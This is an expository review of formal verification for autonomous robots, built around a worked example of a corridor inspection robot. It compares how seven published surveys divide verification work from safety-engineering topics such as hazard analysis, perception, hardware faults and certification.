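# Formal verification of autonomous robots and the scope of safety engineering

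## Decision-making in autonomous robots and what it means to verify it

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, chooses its own actions and carries them out without a person directing each one. Examples include driverless cars, pilotless aircraft, domestic assistants and the vehicles that inspect nuclear plants, though the amount of human supervision varies widely among them. Formal verification uses mathematical methods to show that a system, or a model of it, satisfies a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. In a robot, a natural target for verification is the decision-making component, the software that selects goals, plans or actions, as distinct from the software that handles sensing and motor control. Safety engineering is broader, and includes finding the ways a machine could cause harm, reducing the risk, and justifying the claim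 that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Developers turn to proof because field trials and simulations exercise only some of the situations a program can get into, and early field trials can endanger the people who run them. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, argue that testing and simulation alone cannot establish that an autonomous robot is correct. A proof covers every situation in the model, but the model may omit situations that the robot meets in the world, and this is the source of much of the field's difficulty.

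### From sensor reading to motor command

Engineers usually split a robot's software into layers. Luckcuck and colleagues describe a functional layer at the bottom that controls the hardware, a middle layer that carries messages between programs, and a decision-making component on top. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) gives an example of decision-making in a rover that inspects hot spots on a grid map. The rover's goal-reasoning agent picks the hottest location as the next destination unless the battery needs charging, a planner computes obstacle-free routes, and a plan-reasoning agent selects the shortest. Other components detect obstacles, measure heat and turn the chosen route into instructions for the hardware.

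The middle layer is often ROS, the Robot Operating System, which despite its name is middleware. A robot using ROS runs as a network of programs, called nodes, that publish data to named channels and subscribe to the channels they need. The second generation, ROS 2, uses an open communication standard also used in military, spacecraft and financial systems, according to *Robot Operating System 2* (2022). The redesign addressed security and reliability, which the original developers had not prioritized.

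Suppose a small wheeled robot has to drive down a corridor and read a pressure gauge, using ROS 2 and Nav2, an open-source navigation package. A laser scanner publishes a sweep of distances, which Nav2 enters in a costmap, a grid that marks each cell as free, occupied, unknown or close to an obstacle. A behaviour tree, a branching structure of tasks that the software steps through repeatedly, requests a route from a planner and passes it to a controller. The controller works out a forward speed and a turning rate that will keep the robot on the route. If the robot gets stuck, the tree can start a recovery action such as backing up.

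That pair of numbers passes through other programs before the robot moves. A smoother can fill in the gaps between commands. In an example on ROS Index, a catalogue of ROS software, the local planner issues 20 commands a second and the smoother issues 100. Nav2's Collision Monitor can then override the result. If more than a set number of scan points fall inside a stop zone around the robot, the monitor sets the velocity to zero until the obstacle has gone. It takes 4 to 5 milliseconds to process a 360-point scan. Its developers say it has no hard real-time safety certification because it runs on an ordinary processor with whatever sensors the user has.

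Finally a motor controller converts the motion of the body into the motion of two wheels. For forward speed v, turning rate ω and distance w between the wheels, ros2_control's *Wheeled Mobile Robot Kinematics* gives

v_left = v − ωw/2 and v_right = v + ωw/2,

and dividing by the wheel radius yields the rotation rates. In ros2_control's *DiffBot* demonstration, a command of 0.7 metres per second forward and 1.0 radian per second of turn becomes 43.33 for the left wheel and 50.00 for the right, figures that fit wheels of 1.5 centimetres radius set 10 centimetres apart. Sensors on the wheels report the movement back, the scanner takes another sweep from the new position, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call the whole circuit of software, body, sensors and surroundings the closed loop.

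Errors can enter at any point on this path even when every decision at the top is correct. If a technician sets the wheel radius in ros2_control's *diff_drive_controller* to half its true value, the robot drives at twice the commanded speed. By default, the same controller treats a velocity command as stale after half a second. If the programs that send it commands crash, a robot moving at 0.7 metres per second can travel another 35 centimetres before the controller begins to stop it.

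*Cross-layer Formal Verification of Robotic Systems* (2024) calls verifying all layers of a robotic system together impossible in practice, because the systems are too complex and some combinations of the mathematical theories involved make verification undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. Researchers have therefore developed separate techniques for each layer, and a proof about one layer rests on assumptions about the others. For instance, Luckcuck and colleagues observe that developers often simply assume the middleware is sound.

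How the decision-making component works also limits what anyone can prove about it. Luckcuck (2020), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, recommends explicit rules and logical statements for a robot's high-level decisions, because people and tools can inspect them. Neural networks suit tasks that are hard to describe this way, such as recognising objects, but their outputs are much harder to verify. He advises confining them to those tasks and building the architecture so that their mistakes cannot pass straight to the motors.

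### Verification and validation

Software engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking whether the system meets its specification, or, in Barry Boehm's informal version, which Luckcuck quotes, "Am I building the product right?" Validation means checking whether the specification serves its intended purpose, or "Am I building the right product?" Some writers use "verification" more broadly. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) uses it to mean the process that establishes justified confidence in a system's safe and correct operation.

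Suppose the gauge-reading robot's specification is "never move while a person is in the zone", where the zone is the corridor between the robot's dock and the gauge. Verification can show that the software obeys this rule, but not that the corridor was the right area to choose, or that the plant's staff can work around a robot that stops whenever one of them walks past. Obeying the rule also doesn't guarantee that the robot reads the gauge, because a robot that never moves obeys it too.

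### Transition systems and temporal logic

To prove anything about the rule, an engineer first needs a mathematical object for it to be true or false of. The standard choice for software that moves in discrete steps is a transition system. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, define it as a tuple (S, A, →, I, AP, L):

- S is a set of states and A a set of actions;
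- → is the transition relation, a set of triples (s, a, s′), each meaning that action a can take the system from state s to state s′;
- I is the set of initial states;
- AP is a set of atomic propositions, simple yes-or-no facts such as "moving";
- L is a labelling function that gives, for each state, the propositions true in it.

A run of the system is a sequence of states that begins in I and follows the transition relation. A state can have several possible successors, which lets the model represent whatever the software does not control, such as when somebody opens a door.

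Linear temporal logic, or LTL, expresses properties of runs. It adds operators for time to the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→, here between formulas rather than states). For any formulas φ and ψ, evaluated at a given position in a run:

- G φ ("always") holds if φ is true at that position and at every later one.
- F φ ("eventually") holds if φ is true at that position or at some later one.
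- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ is true at that position or some later one, and φ is true at every position before that.

A system satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the start of every run. G can be defined using F, since "always φ" means the same as "not eventually not φ". The formula φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") requires ψ to happen eventually. For example, ¬moving U released requires both that the robot stay still until an operator releases it and that the release happen at some point.

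The operators combine. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must visit two offices again and again, never be in the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at least once. "Again and again" becomes G F office1 ∧ G F office2, the conference-room rule becomes G (busy → ¬conference), and the break room needs only F breakroom. The rule for the gauge robot has the same shape as the one for the conference room:

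G (person → ¬moving)

### An inspection robot in five states

A first design for the robot checks the corridor once, before setting off. Five states are enough to model a single trip to the gauge.

| State | Situation | True propositions | Possible next states, first design | Possible next states, repaired design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ready* | Robot stopped, corridor empty | none | *Driving*, *Held* | *Driving*, *Held* |
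| *Held* | Robot stopped, person in corridor | person | *Held*, *Ready* | *Held*, *Ready* |
| *Driving* | Robot moving, corridor empty | moving | *Inspecting*, *Conflict* | *Inspecting*, *Held* |
| *Conflict* | Robot moving, person in corridor | moving, person | *Driving*, *Inspecting* | no run arrives here |
| *Inspecting* | Robot parked at the gauge | inspecting | *Inspecting* | *Inspecting* |

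*Ready* is the only initial state. The model leaves people out once the robot has parked, because a parked robot cannot break this rule. Such simplifications keep models small, but each must be justified.

A model checker, the program that carries out the search, starts from *Ready* and collects every state it can reach. One step leads to *Driving* and *Held*. From *Driving* another step leads to *Inspecting* or, if someone walks in, to *Conflict*. There the propositions "person" and "moving" are both true, so the formula fails, and the checker returns the path that led to the failure:

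*Ready* → *Driving* → *Conflict*

This counterexample is a sequence of events in which the corridor was empty, the robot set off, and a person then came in. The designer can immediately see that checking the corridor once before departure is not enough.

To fix this, the robot keeps checking for people while it drives and stops when one appears. In the model, a person entering now moves the robot from *Driving* to *Held*. When the checker runs again from *Ready*, it reaches *Driving* and *Held*, and from *Driving* it also reaches *Inspecting*. *Held* leads only to itself or back to *Ready*, and *Inspecting* leads only to itself, so there are no new states to find and the search is complete. "Person" and "moving" are never both true in any of the four reachable states, so the property holds on every run, including infinite ones.

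The repaired robot may still never read the gauge. The property F inspecting fails on the run *Ready* → *Held* → *Held* → …, in which somebody enters the corridor and never leaves. No finite path can refute an "eventually" property, so for these the checker looks for a loop that avoids the goal for ever. The designer cannot remove this loop without weakening the safety rule, but can state an assumption about the people instead:

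F G ¬person → F inspecting

In the repaired model, if the corridor stays empty from some moment on, the robot eventually inspects the gauge, because *Ready* can then lead only to *Driving* and *Driving* only to *Inspecting*. This property pairs an assumption with a guarantee, a form that Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe as a fundamental pattern that many specifications follow. The guarantee can be relied on only if the assumption is true, so somebody has to find out whether the corridor does eventually stay empty.

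The repair also depends on a less obvious assumption. The transition from *Driving* to *Held* treats the person's arrival, the laser scan, the decision and the braking as one instantaneous step. A robot travelling at 0.7 metres per second and braking at 1 metre per second squared needs 0.7 seconds and about 25 centimetres to stop. For those 0.7 seconds the physical robot is in *Conflict*, the state that the proof rules out. No robot with mass can satisfy the rule as written if people may step into the corridor without warning. The engineer must either detect people earlier or rewrite the rule to allow a stopping time. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers about a metre while the robot brakes, so earlier detection means the scanner must pick them up at least that far outside the boundary. If the engineer rewrites the rule instead, they must check whether the new rule still protects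 people.

### Model checking, theorem proving and runtime verification

The worked example uses model checking, an exhaustive search that ends in confirmation or a counterexample. Luckcuck counts automation among the method's main attractions, and variants handle clock time and probabilities. Some tools examine the program itself instead of a hand-built model. He describes how Webster and colleagues used one to check that the software agent flying a pilotless aircraft obeyed rules drawn from the UK's Rules of the Air. The guarantee covers every run of the model or program examined, assuming its states and transitions match the real system closely enough. The main drawback is state-space explosion. If the model of the corridor recorded the robot's cell on a 100-by-100 grid, one person's cell on the same grid and ten battery levels, it would have a billion combinations (10,000 × 10,000 × 10).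 A second person would raise that to ten trillion.

Theorem proving replaces the search with a logical argument, usually built with a software assistant that checks each step, and it can handle infinitely many states. Let n be the number of people in the corridor, with no upper limit, and let the rule be that the robot is stationary whenever n is greater than zero. At the start n is zero, so the rule holds. Suppose it holds at some later moment. If a person enters, the robot stops. If a person leaves, the robot does not start moving, and by assumption it was already stationary. The robot can set off only when n is zero, and it stops when it reaches the gauge. Every action preserves the rule, so it always holds, for any number of people. The result is as general as the description of the system allows, but it assumes that the description is true, including that the robot really does stop when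 someone enters. Luckcuck considers the method powerful but harder to learn than model checking, and its results harder to explain to people without mathematical training.

Runtime verification checks only the run in progress, so it establishes nothing about other runs. A program called a monitor compares events from the running robot with a formal specification. For the gauge robot, it would watch the messages for "person" and "moving" and react if both were true at once, by writing to a log, alerting an operator or, in stronger versions, blocking the motion command. Because a monitor needs no model of the environment, it can catch situations the designers did not anticipate. It can also test the assumptions behind an earlier proof. Luckcuck cites work in which a model checker first established that an autonomous vehicle keeps a safe distance from others, given a model of the traffic. On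 the road, the vehicle enters a safe stop mode if its surroundings stop matching that model. A monitor uses memory, processor time and sometimes network capacity, and if it only reports violations, it does not itself prevent collisions.

All three methods depend on what the sensors report. If a pillar hides a person from the scanner, the software sets "person" to false even though someone is in the corridor. The model checker's result and the theorem still hold, and the monitor raises no alarm. Roboticists call the difference between a model or simulation and the physical world the reality gap. The gap is sometimes small. Luckcuck and colleagues report a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues in which a crude simulation reproduced all but one of the 33 bugs from a robot's field test. But that figure covers only bugs that the field test had already found.

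### Hazards, risk and safe states

Safety engineers start with the harm a robot could cause. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a robot moving near a person or parked across an emergency exit. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. A robot may bump slowly into someone's boot every week and do little harm, while one that falls down a stairwell may do so only once in its working life but kill someone. Hazard analysis is the structured search for hazards. The analyst goes through the robot's parts and functions and asks what would happen if each one failed, or acted too early, too late or not at all.

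Ideally the formal specification comes out of that search. The developers of the hot-spot rover in *Adventures in FRET and Specification* conducted a hazard analysis on a model of its architecture and defined 28 requirements. They wrote these in FRET, a tool that translates structured English into temporal logic, before verifying them. The rule about people in the corridor would similarly come from an entry reading "robot strikes person while driving". But Luckcuck and colleagues say it is extremely difficult to capture every unsafe situation in advance, and if the analysts miss a hazard, there is no requirement to verify for it.

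Many safety measures work by bringing the robot to a safe state, in which it can remain without causing harm. For the gauge robot this is usually *Held*, stationary with the brakes on, but a stationary robot can obstruct a narrow corridor during an evacuation. A robot in flight cannot reach a safe state merely by stopping its motors. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on drones that inspect underground mines, where there is no satellite positioning and a drone can lose its signal. Hazards there included flying too close to surfaces, collision and, at worst, fire or explosion. The project's engineers concentrated on a return-to-home function that lets the drone retrace its path and land after a failure. Reaching the safe state therefore requires a flight that must work just after something else has failed.

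A safety case brings such evidence together in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case for the gauge robot could cite the model-checking result to support one claim, that the decision-making component commands a stop whenever the software registers a person in the corridor. Claims about the stopping distance would need brake tests, and claims about the scanner's ability to detect people would need measurements in the actual corridor.

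Suppose the robot carries a spare battery on its top deck. A person steps into the corridor, the scanner detects them in time, and the robot brakes hard. The battery slides off the deck and hits the person's foot. The model represents this as the step from *Driving* to *Held*, and G (person → ¬moving) holds throughout the run. No proposition in the model refers to the battery. An engineer could add one, "payload secured", and have the checker confirm that the robot never departs unless this is true, but only a load test on the latch would show whether the battery stays in place under braking.

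## What the reviews count as verification and what they leave to safety engineering

A reader looking for help with the gauge robot's loose battery will get different answers from different reviews. Reviews of formal methods concentrate on a robot's software and its specification, while reviews of robot safety begin with what could go wrong and treat proof as one technique among several. Most authors state what they searched for and what they left out, so readers can work out which topics each group expects another to handle.

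Luckcuck and colleagues contrast their 2019 survey of formal methods with a survey of safety-critical robots by Guiochet, Machin and Waeselynck (2017), which named seven areas for research, including formal verification. The other six are modelling the physical environment, building controllers that are correct by construction, identifying and monitoring hazardous situations, modelling human-robot interaction, monitoring safety online in a way that adapts to the robot's context, and producing evidence for certification. Several of these areas supply something a proof needs, such as a model of the surroundings or a hazard to rule out.

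### Different meanings of safety, verification and robot

In formal methods, a safety property is a statement that something bad never happens, and Farrell and colleagues define safety this way in their 2026 report. The engineer specifies what counts as bad. The rule G (person → ¬moving) is a safety property, and so is a rule that the robot never writes the same log entry twice. Each run either satisfies the property or violates it.

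Safety engineers treat safety as a matter of degree. *Safeguarding autonomous systems* (Müller, Jung and colleagues, 2022), a review from the University of Stuttgart, follows the functional-safety standard 61508 in defining safety as systematically reducing risk to a tolerable level. Suppose the gauge robot's scanner misses one in every 10,000 people who enter the corridor, and 200 people enter each day. The scanner will then miss someone about once every 50 days. The formal result still holds, but a safety engineer would ask how fast the robot is likely to be moving when it reaches that person, and whether it could pin them against a wall.

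Leahy and colleagues describe the step that connects the two meanings. Their example is a requirement that a vehicle have fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Nobody can check this directly before deployment. If accidents occur at a constant rate, a fleet of 100 cars driving 12 hours a day would need almost seven years without an accident to demonstrate it with 95 per cent confidence. Engineers therefore derive reliability requirements for the sensors, actuators and control system, which together should achieve the accident rate. Formal verification can address some of these requirements. Leahy and colleagues say that verifying the derivation, including its completeness, still needs research.

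The word "verification" has no fixed meaning either. *Testing, Validation, and Verification of Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz, 2022) uses "testing" as its general term, which covers physical trials, simulation, runtime monitoring and model checking. Leahy and colleagues define verification broadly but deliberately leave validation, evidence collection and certification out of their paper.

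The reviewers also disagree on which machines to include. Luckcuck and colleagues' 2019 survey accepts everything from human-controlled robots to fully autonomous ones. Araujo and colleagues exclude robots that a person controls remotely. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, require a physical platform that can navigate through air, space or water, or over ground, which seems to rule out an arm bolted to a factory floor. Leahy and colleagues call the typical assembly-plant robot automated rather than autonomous, because its surroundings are so tightly controlled that engineers can predict all its behaviour. A remotely operated arm in a nuclear plant would therefore qualify only for the 2019 survey.

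### How the reviewers found their papers

Luckcuck and colleagues asked what makes autonomous robots hard to specify and verify, which formalisms and tools researchers use in response, and where those formalisms and tools fall short. On 21 May 2018 they ran three queries on Google Scholar and read the first five pages of results, keeping to papers published from 2007 onwards. They examined 156 papers and judged 63 in scope. They also followed references from those 63 to other work, which they discuss but leave out of their counts. Of the 63, 33 describe the robot as a state-transition system, the kind of model used for the gauge robot, and 27 express the required properties in temporal logic.

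The reviews explicitly exclude detailed modelling of human behaviour, on the grounds that it is beyond the current capabilities of formal methods. They also leave out mechanical, materials and physics issues, because their subject is the software that controls the robot. They cover methods built on systems of differential equations only as parts of hybrid approaches, which combine discrete decisions with continuous motion.

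Azaiez and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2019 survey, repeated it on a much larger scale. They asked which formal approaches researchers use, whether machine learning has changed this, and how the field has developed. Their searches of the ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore and Google Scholar covered 2007 to 2024 and returned 20,764 results, 14,568 of them from ACM. Keyword filters on titles, abstracts and keywords reduced these to 428 papers, and the team kept 181 after reading the full texts.

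Model checking appears in 130 of the 181 papers (72 per cent), runtime verification in 24 and theorem proving in 18. Formal synthesis, which generates a plan or controller from a specification instead of checking an existing one, is counted 32 times. These counts overlap because some papers use more than one approach. Azaiez and colleagues classify 136 papers as using a single approach and 31 as combining several, which leaves 14 unaccounted for.

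They acknowledge that this ranking may favour model checking, runtime verification and theorem proving because their search strings named those three methods. They say they can draw no conclusion about how common the three are compared with methods they did not search for by name. The figure of 130 is good evidence that model checking is widespread, but it does not establish its share of the whole field.

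The choice of databases may have introduced another bias. Azaiez and colleagues did not search Springer's collection directly, because it did not support the searches and bulk exports they needed. They could find Springer papers only through Google Scholar, where their export tool stopped at 999 results. Springer publishes the proceedings of SAFECOMP, a computer safety conference where, for example, Webster and colleagues presented work on using formal methods to certify pilotless aircraft. Araujo and colleagues searched the same three sources as Azaiez and colleagues, and Müller and colleagues searched only IEEE Xplore and ScienceDirect. All three reviews may therefore undercount papers that connect proofs to safety evidence.

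Araujo and colleagues, from King's College London and the IT University of Copenhagen, asked more practical questions: what models researchers use to test robots, how they measure success, which tools are available, and what evidence there is that the techniques work on large or industrial systems. They started from 26 papers chosen with domain experts and invited 50 academics and 15 industry specialists to comment on the first results. Eight sent detailed comments. After several revised searches they had 10,709 results, which they cut to 1,247 by screening titles and then to 195 by screening abstracts. They excluded papers that test only a robot's physical parts and most papers that test a single unit in isolation.

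Müller and colleagues asked which tasks a safe autonomous system must perform, what assumptions researchers make when they argue that a system is safe, and how they measure safety. They searched for work on autonomy and safety published between January 2016 and April 2020. They selected 40 of 204 publications, dropping those that contributed little to their questions or repeated an approach already covered. They also left out papers on how security affects safety, citing earlier reviews of that subject.

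Leahy and colleagues did no such search and instead recorded the consensus of a working group within the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, with members from industry, academia and government. Their list of challenges is informed opinion, so readers can't use it to estimate how much research exists on each one.

### What the testing papers measured

The review by Araujo and colleagues gives some indication of how often researchers who verify robots also deal with risk. Only about a third of its 195 papers include any measure of how efficient, effective or thorough the technique is. Among the papers that measure the quality of the robot itself, 13 look at collisions or obstacle avoidance, one counts hazards and the steps taken to reduce risk, and one measures the severity of failures. These figures are only a rough guide, because a project can carry out a hazard analysis without counting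 the hazards. They do suggest that researchers usually choose a specific bad event in advance, most often a collision, and seldom report how serious it would be.

Evidence from practice is also scarce. Araujo and colleagues found that 20 techniques, about one in ten, had been evaluated in an industrial context. Roughly half of the remaining case studies used small-scale models, which they say are often unrepresentative of real systems. A safety engineer who cites one of these techniques as evidence will usually have to show separately that it works on the machine in question.

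### Challenges outside and inside the robot

Luckcuck and colleagues sort the difficulties of formal verification into external challenges, which arise regardless of the robot's design, and internal challenges, which come from how engineers build it. The two external challenges are modelling the physical environment and providing evidence for certification and public trust.

Some researchers verify the robot's decisions and ignore its environment, while others assume that the environment is known in advance and does not change. A common compromise is to have another component turn sensor readings into true-or-false statements, which the verified component then reasons about. The proposition "person" in the gauge robot's model is one of these statements. Luckcuck and colleagues warn that this approach can still implicitly assume a known, unchanging environment.

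Probabilistic models make some of the uncertainty explicit. In one study that Luckcuck and colleagues describe, researchers modelled a domestic assistant robot and the other actors in the home, and gave each behaviour in the model a probability. A model checker can then calculate how likely an outcome is, but only from the behaviour that somebody included. If nobody thought of a child riding on the robot, the calculation leaves that out.

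Certification is difficult because, when software replaces an aircraft's crew, authorities must assess the software's decisions as well as the aircraft. They certify conventional aircraft on the assumption that a qualified crew will be in control. Luckcuck and colleagues report that regulators care more about the evidence of safety than about the method that produced it, and that developers have few guidelines for choosing a formal method. Domestic robots have no strong certification requirements, but their makers still have to convince people that the robots are safe and will do nothing unexpected or unfriendly.

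The internal challenges concern three kinds of design. An agent-based system places decision-making in a single component, the agent, often as explicit beliefs, goals and plans. This makes the decisions easier to inspect, though engineers must still verify the agent's program. Multi-robot systems add interactions between machines. Self-adaptive and reconfigurable systems change their own behaviour or structure while they run, so the running system may differ from the one engineers verified.

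Robot swarms show how hard it is to discuss software without discussing physical faults. A swarm is a large group of simple robots with no central controller. Luckcuck and colleagues describe work by Winfield and Nembrini, who found that a robot that has partly failed can harm a swarm's mission more than one that has failed completely. In their example, a robot whose wheels had stopped turning but which otherwise worked held the whole swarm in place. Kouvaros and Lomuscio later injected faults into a swarm model and used temporal logic to calculate what proportion of robots could fail before the swarm stopped meeting its specification, even when the total number of robots was unknown. The result is useful only if the injected faults resemble those that occur in real motors and wheels, and hardware engineers have to identify those faults.

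### Learned components and perception

Luckcuck and colleagues searched for papers in 2018, before most of the work on verifying learned robot controllers. Manganaris and colleagues say that survey left systems based on deep learning largely unexamined. Azaiez and colleagues looked specifically for work on such systems and found 31 papers that apply formal methods to at least one learned component. The number published each year has grown since 2018, but it reached only six in 2024. Control synthesis is noticeably more common in these papers than in the rest, and Azaiez and colleagues interpret this as a sign that robots increasingly rely on learning for navigation and control.

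Within machine learning, Manganaris and colleagues cover only learned policies, the programs that turn a robot's observations into actions. Half of their survey deals with using formal specifications to guide learning, and the other half with verifying a policy after training. They report that many verification tools can handle only small or moderately deep networks of a simple type, whereas robot policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models, which are much larger and more complex. They expect progress to come partly from accepting weaker guarantees, such as a high probability of safe behaviour over a short period.

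Some terms in this literature can mislead a safety engineer. Manganaris and colleagues use "certificate" to mean a mathematical function that establishes something about how a system behaves. A barrier certificate, for example, assigns a number to every state so that a boundary separates the safe states from the unsafe ones. The system stays safe if its dynamics never carry it across that boundary. These certificates are unrelated to a regulator's approval, and they are only as reliable as the equations that describe the robot's motion.

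The component that recognises people may be separate from the policy. On the gauge robot, it would be a program that sets "person" to true or false. Manganaris and colleagues concentrate on what the robot does with its observations, and Azaiez and colleagues never discuss perception separately. Araujo and colleagues exclude most tests of isolated units, which would usually rule out tests of an image classifier on its own. Leahy and colleagues describe artificial intelligence as "somewhat orthogonal" to their subject and refer readers to other work. They do explain how hard it is to combine results about sensing, deciding and braking into a single claim, using the example of a rule that a vehicle must stop at least ten feet from a pedestrian it sees.

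Farrell and colleagues give perception much more attention and identify vision-based systems as a priority for future verification. They point out that an error rate means little unless the consequences of each error are also known. A car that mistakes a give-way sign for a stop sign will probably just stop unnecessarily, but one that mistakes it for a 30 mph sign may drive into crossing traffic. In another of their examples, a car mistakes a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus for a pedestrian crossing the road. Each pixel may be correctly labelled as part of a person, so a test of the classifier alone could miss the problem.

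### What researchers on safety assume in turn

From their 40 papers, Müller and colleagues derive five groups of tasks:

- monitoring the system and its surroundings;
- planning safe actions;
- keeping the system's models up to date and combining data from different sensors;
- making decisions that people can understand;
- assessing risk.

They think every safe autonomous system must do all five jobs in some form. They treat formal verification as a way to do some of these jobs rather than as a group of its own. For instance, researchers use it to derive monitoring rules or to prove that a planned route avoids collisions.

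The review is most useful here for its record of assumptions. Konda and colleagues proved that an autonomous vehicle could keep its lane and avoid collisions in a roundabout. Their proof treats the roundabout as two-dimensional and assumes that the position and speed of every road user are known precisely. Cheng and colleagues built tools to reduce design faults in the neural networks used for autonomous driving. They assumed that conventional safety methods had already dealt with all hardware and software faults, which explicitly leaves that part of the problem to safety engineers.

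Safety engineers make comparable assumptions. Two of the papers use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that looks for control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances. For the gauge robot, "start driving" is unsafe when a person is in the corridor, and "stop" may be unsafe when people need to get out. Yan and colleagues automated the search for causes of such actions with a method that finds the ways each module can fail, then discards failures and scenarios that do not lead to a hazard. Müller and colleagues note that this method depends on a small, fixed set of scenarios, because the number of combinations otherwise grows too large. The same state-space explosion limits model checking, so a hazard analysis can miss situations for much the same reason as a formal model.

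Human error receives a little attention. Ramos and colleagues analysed the tasks people perform to avoid collisions and how they can fail. Allal and colleagues studied mistakes in maintaining the strainers that filter a ship's seawater intake. In both cases, analysts assessed the risk by hand and in advance, assuming conditions would stay the same. A verified navigation program would be of limited use if the ship's engine overheated because someone had refitted a strainer incorrectly.

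### Eleven case studies side by side

Farrell and colleagues come closest to combining the two literatures. Their report came out of a five-day workshop in June 2024 with 30 participants and compares 11 case studies in two tables. The first lists each system's domain, type of autonomy, use of machine learning, human role and main hazards. The second lists the regulatory setting, the techniques used, the evidence available and the problems that remain. The systems range from a robotic arm for grasping space debris to a program that helps hospital staff assess emergency patients.

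Every case study has an entry for hazards or concerns. For a robot that hands a table leg to a factory worker, the hazard is handing it over when the person's hand is in the wrong position or pressing with the wrong force. For the hospital program, the hazards include misdiagnosis and inappropriate referral. But the entries leave out how likely each hazard is and how the developers found it.

Only one of the 11 projects, on mine-inspection drones, lists hazard analysis among its techniques. It also lists risk assessment, an analysis of how one failure can cause others, laboratory tests and simulation, but no model checking, theorem proving or runtime verification. At least seven of the other ten projects used a formal technique. Of these, an underwater vehicle project came closest to hazard analysis. Its developers managed risk with bowtie diagrams, which trace the possible causes of an accident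 on one side and its consequences on the other. The pattern suggests that combining hazard analysis with formal verification is not yet routine, although a summary table can omit work that a project did, and the hot-spot rover described earlier, which is not among the 11, had both.

Machine learning is "not central" to eight of the case studies, so the collection is more informative about robots with explicit rules than about those with learned policies. A group at the workshop scored the systems from 0 to 5 on various characteristics. Every system scored 4 or 5 for risk, while scores for regulation ranged from 1 to 5. The participants describe the scores as subjective, and the scores are best used to start a discussion about which technique suits which robot.

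The column of open problems lists several gaps between a formal result and a decision to deploy. The mine drone needs stronger evidence that it can operate in harsh underground conditions. Researchers verified the domestic robot's decision rules by model checking, but homes change and contain people with different needs. Farrell and colleagues consider it an open question how to combine results from different techniques in a single safety argument, or even how to be sure that two techniques have checked the same property.

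### Exclusions, brief mentions and silences

The table below compares the seven works on eight topics. "Covered" means the authors give the topic a category, a research question or an extended discussion. "Brief" means they mention it in passing or it comes up in only a few of the papers they review. "Excluded" means they explicitly leave it out, and "partly excluded" means they explicitly leave out some of it. "Outside scope" means their stated questions do not include the topic, but they do not explicitly exclude it. "Absent" means they never raise it.

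| Topic | Luckcuck and colleagues | Azaiez and colleagues | Manganaris and colleagues | Leahy and colleagues | Araujo and colleagues | Müller and colleagues | Farrell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Brief | Absent | Outside scope | Brief | Brief | Covered | Covered |
| Human behaviour | Partly excluded | Brief | Outside scope | Brief | Brief | Brief | Covered |
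| Hardware faults | Partly excluded | Absent | Outside scope | Brief | Partly excluded | Brief | Brief |
| Perception | Brief | Absent | Brief | Brief | Brief | Covered | Covered |
| Learned components | Brief | Covered | Covered | Partly excluded | Partly excluded | Covered | Covered |
| Security | Brief | Brief | Brief | Absent | Outside scope | Excluded | Brief |
| Operation after deployment | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
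| Certification | Covered | Brief | Outside scope | Excluded | Brief | Brief | Covered |

Hardware faults and security are the only topics that no work covers fully. Security affects safety because an attacker who can send false messages to the gauge robot can also make it ignore people. Müller and colleagues refer readers to the reviews that deal with security. Leahy and colleagues do not mention it, so readers cannot tell whether the working group considered it and set it aside.

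Operation after deployment seems to be the best-covered topic, but the reviews mostly discuss runtime monitors. Leahy and colleagues illustrate the limits of monitors with a car whose brakes have weakened. A monitor can detect that the car no longer slows down as quickly as it should, but a person or another system must decide whether the car should brake earlier, avoid certain conditions or stop altogether, and then verify that this response is safe. The reviews discuss maintenance and accident investigation far less.

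### Whether depth requires a narrow scope

The narrow scope of some reviews is reasonable, because no review can treat every aspect of robot safety in detail. An engineer choosing a logic for a verification project will learn more from a survey that classifies 63 papers by formalism than from one that also covers gearboxes and insurance. Leahy and colleagues make a similar argument when they say that most earlier road maps were either confined to a single domain or so broad that they included education and governance. The wider reviews do lose some detail. Müller and colleagues cover 40 papers across road, sea and air vehicles, factories, medicine and general methods, and usually have room for only a paragraph on each. Farrell and colleagues describe the hazards of each system in a line.

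The defence works well for mechanical and materials engineering. Someone who verifies the gauge robot's decisions does not need to know how to design a battery latch, provided that somebody else does and the two talk to each other. The defence works less well for human behaviour, because a verifier rarely needs to model a person in full, which Luckcuck and colleagues rightly say is impossible. The team working on the table-leg handover considered only the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure. They combined formal verification with simulation and physical experiments, using the results of one technique to improve the others. Such a small model may leave out behaviour that matters, but experiments with people can reveal some of it.

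Reviewers also tend to return to topics they have excluded. Leahy and colleagues leave validation out of their paper, yet in discussing decision-making they say that it should ideally be incorporated with verification. A proof that a robot obeys a bad rule has little value. For the same reason, hazard identification is a poor topic to exclude. A reviewer who ignores it cannot judge whether the proofs in a survey address the dangers that the robots pose.

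This information would also take little space to include. Luckcuck and colleagues list the formalisms, tools and case study for each of the 63 papers they review. Without changing the scope, they could have added two columns, one for where the specification came from and one for the main assumptions behind the result. Müller and colleagues recorded assumptions for most of the 40 papers they reviewed, often in a sentence or two. For the gauge robot, the entries might be "hazard analysis: robot strikes person while driving" and "scanner detects everyone; robot stops instantly". A safety engineer could see from these entries what was left to test.

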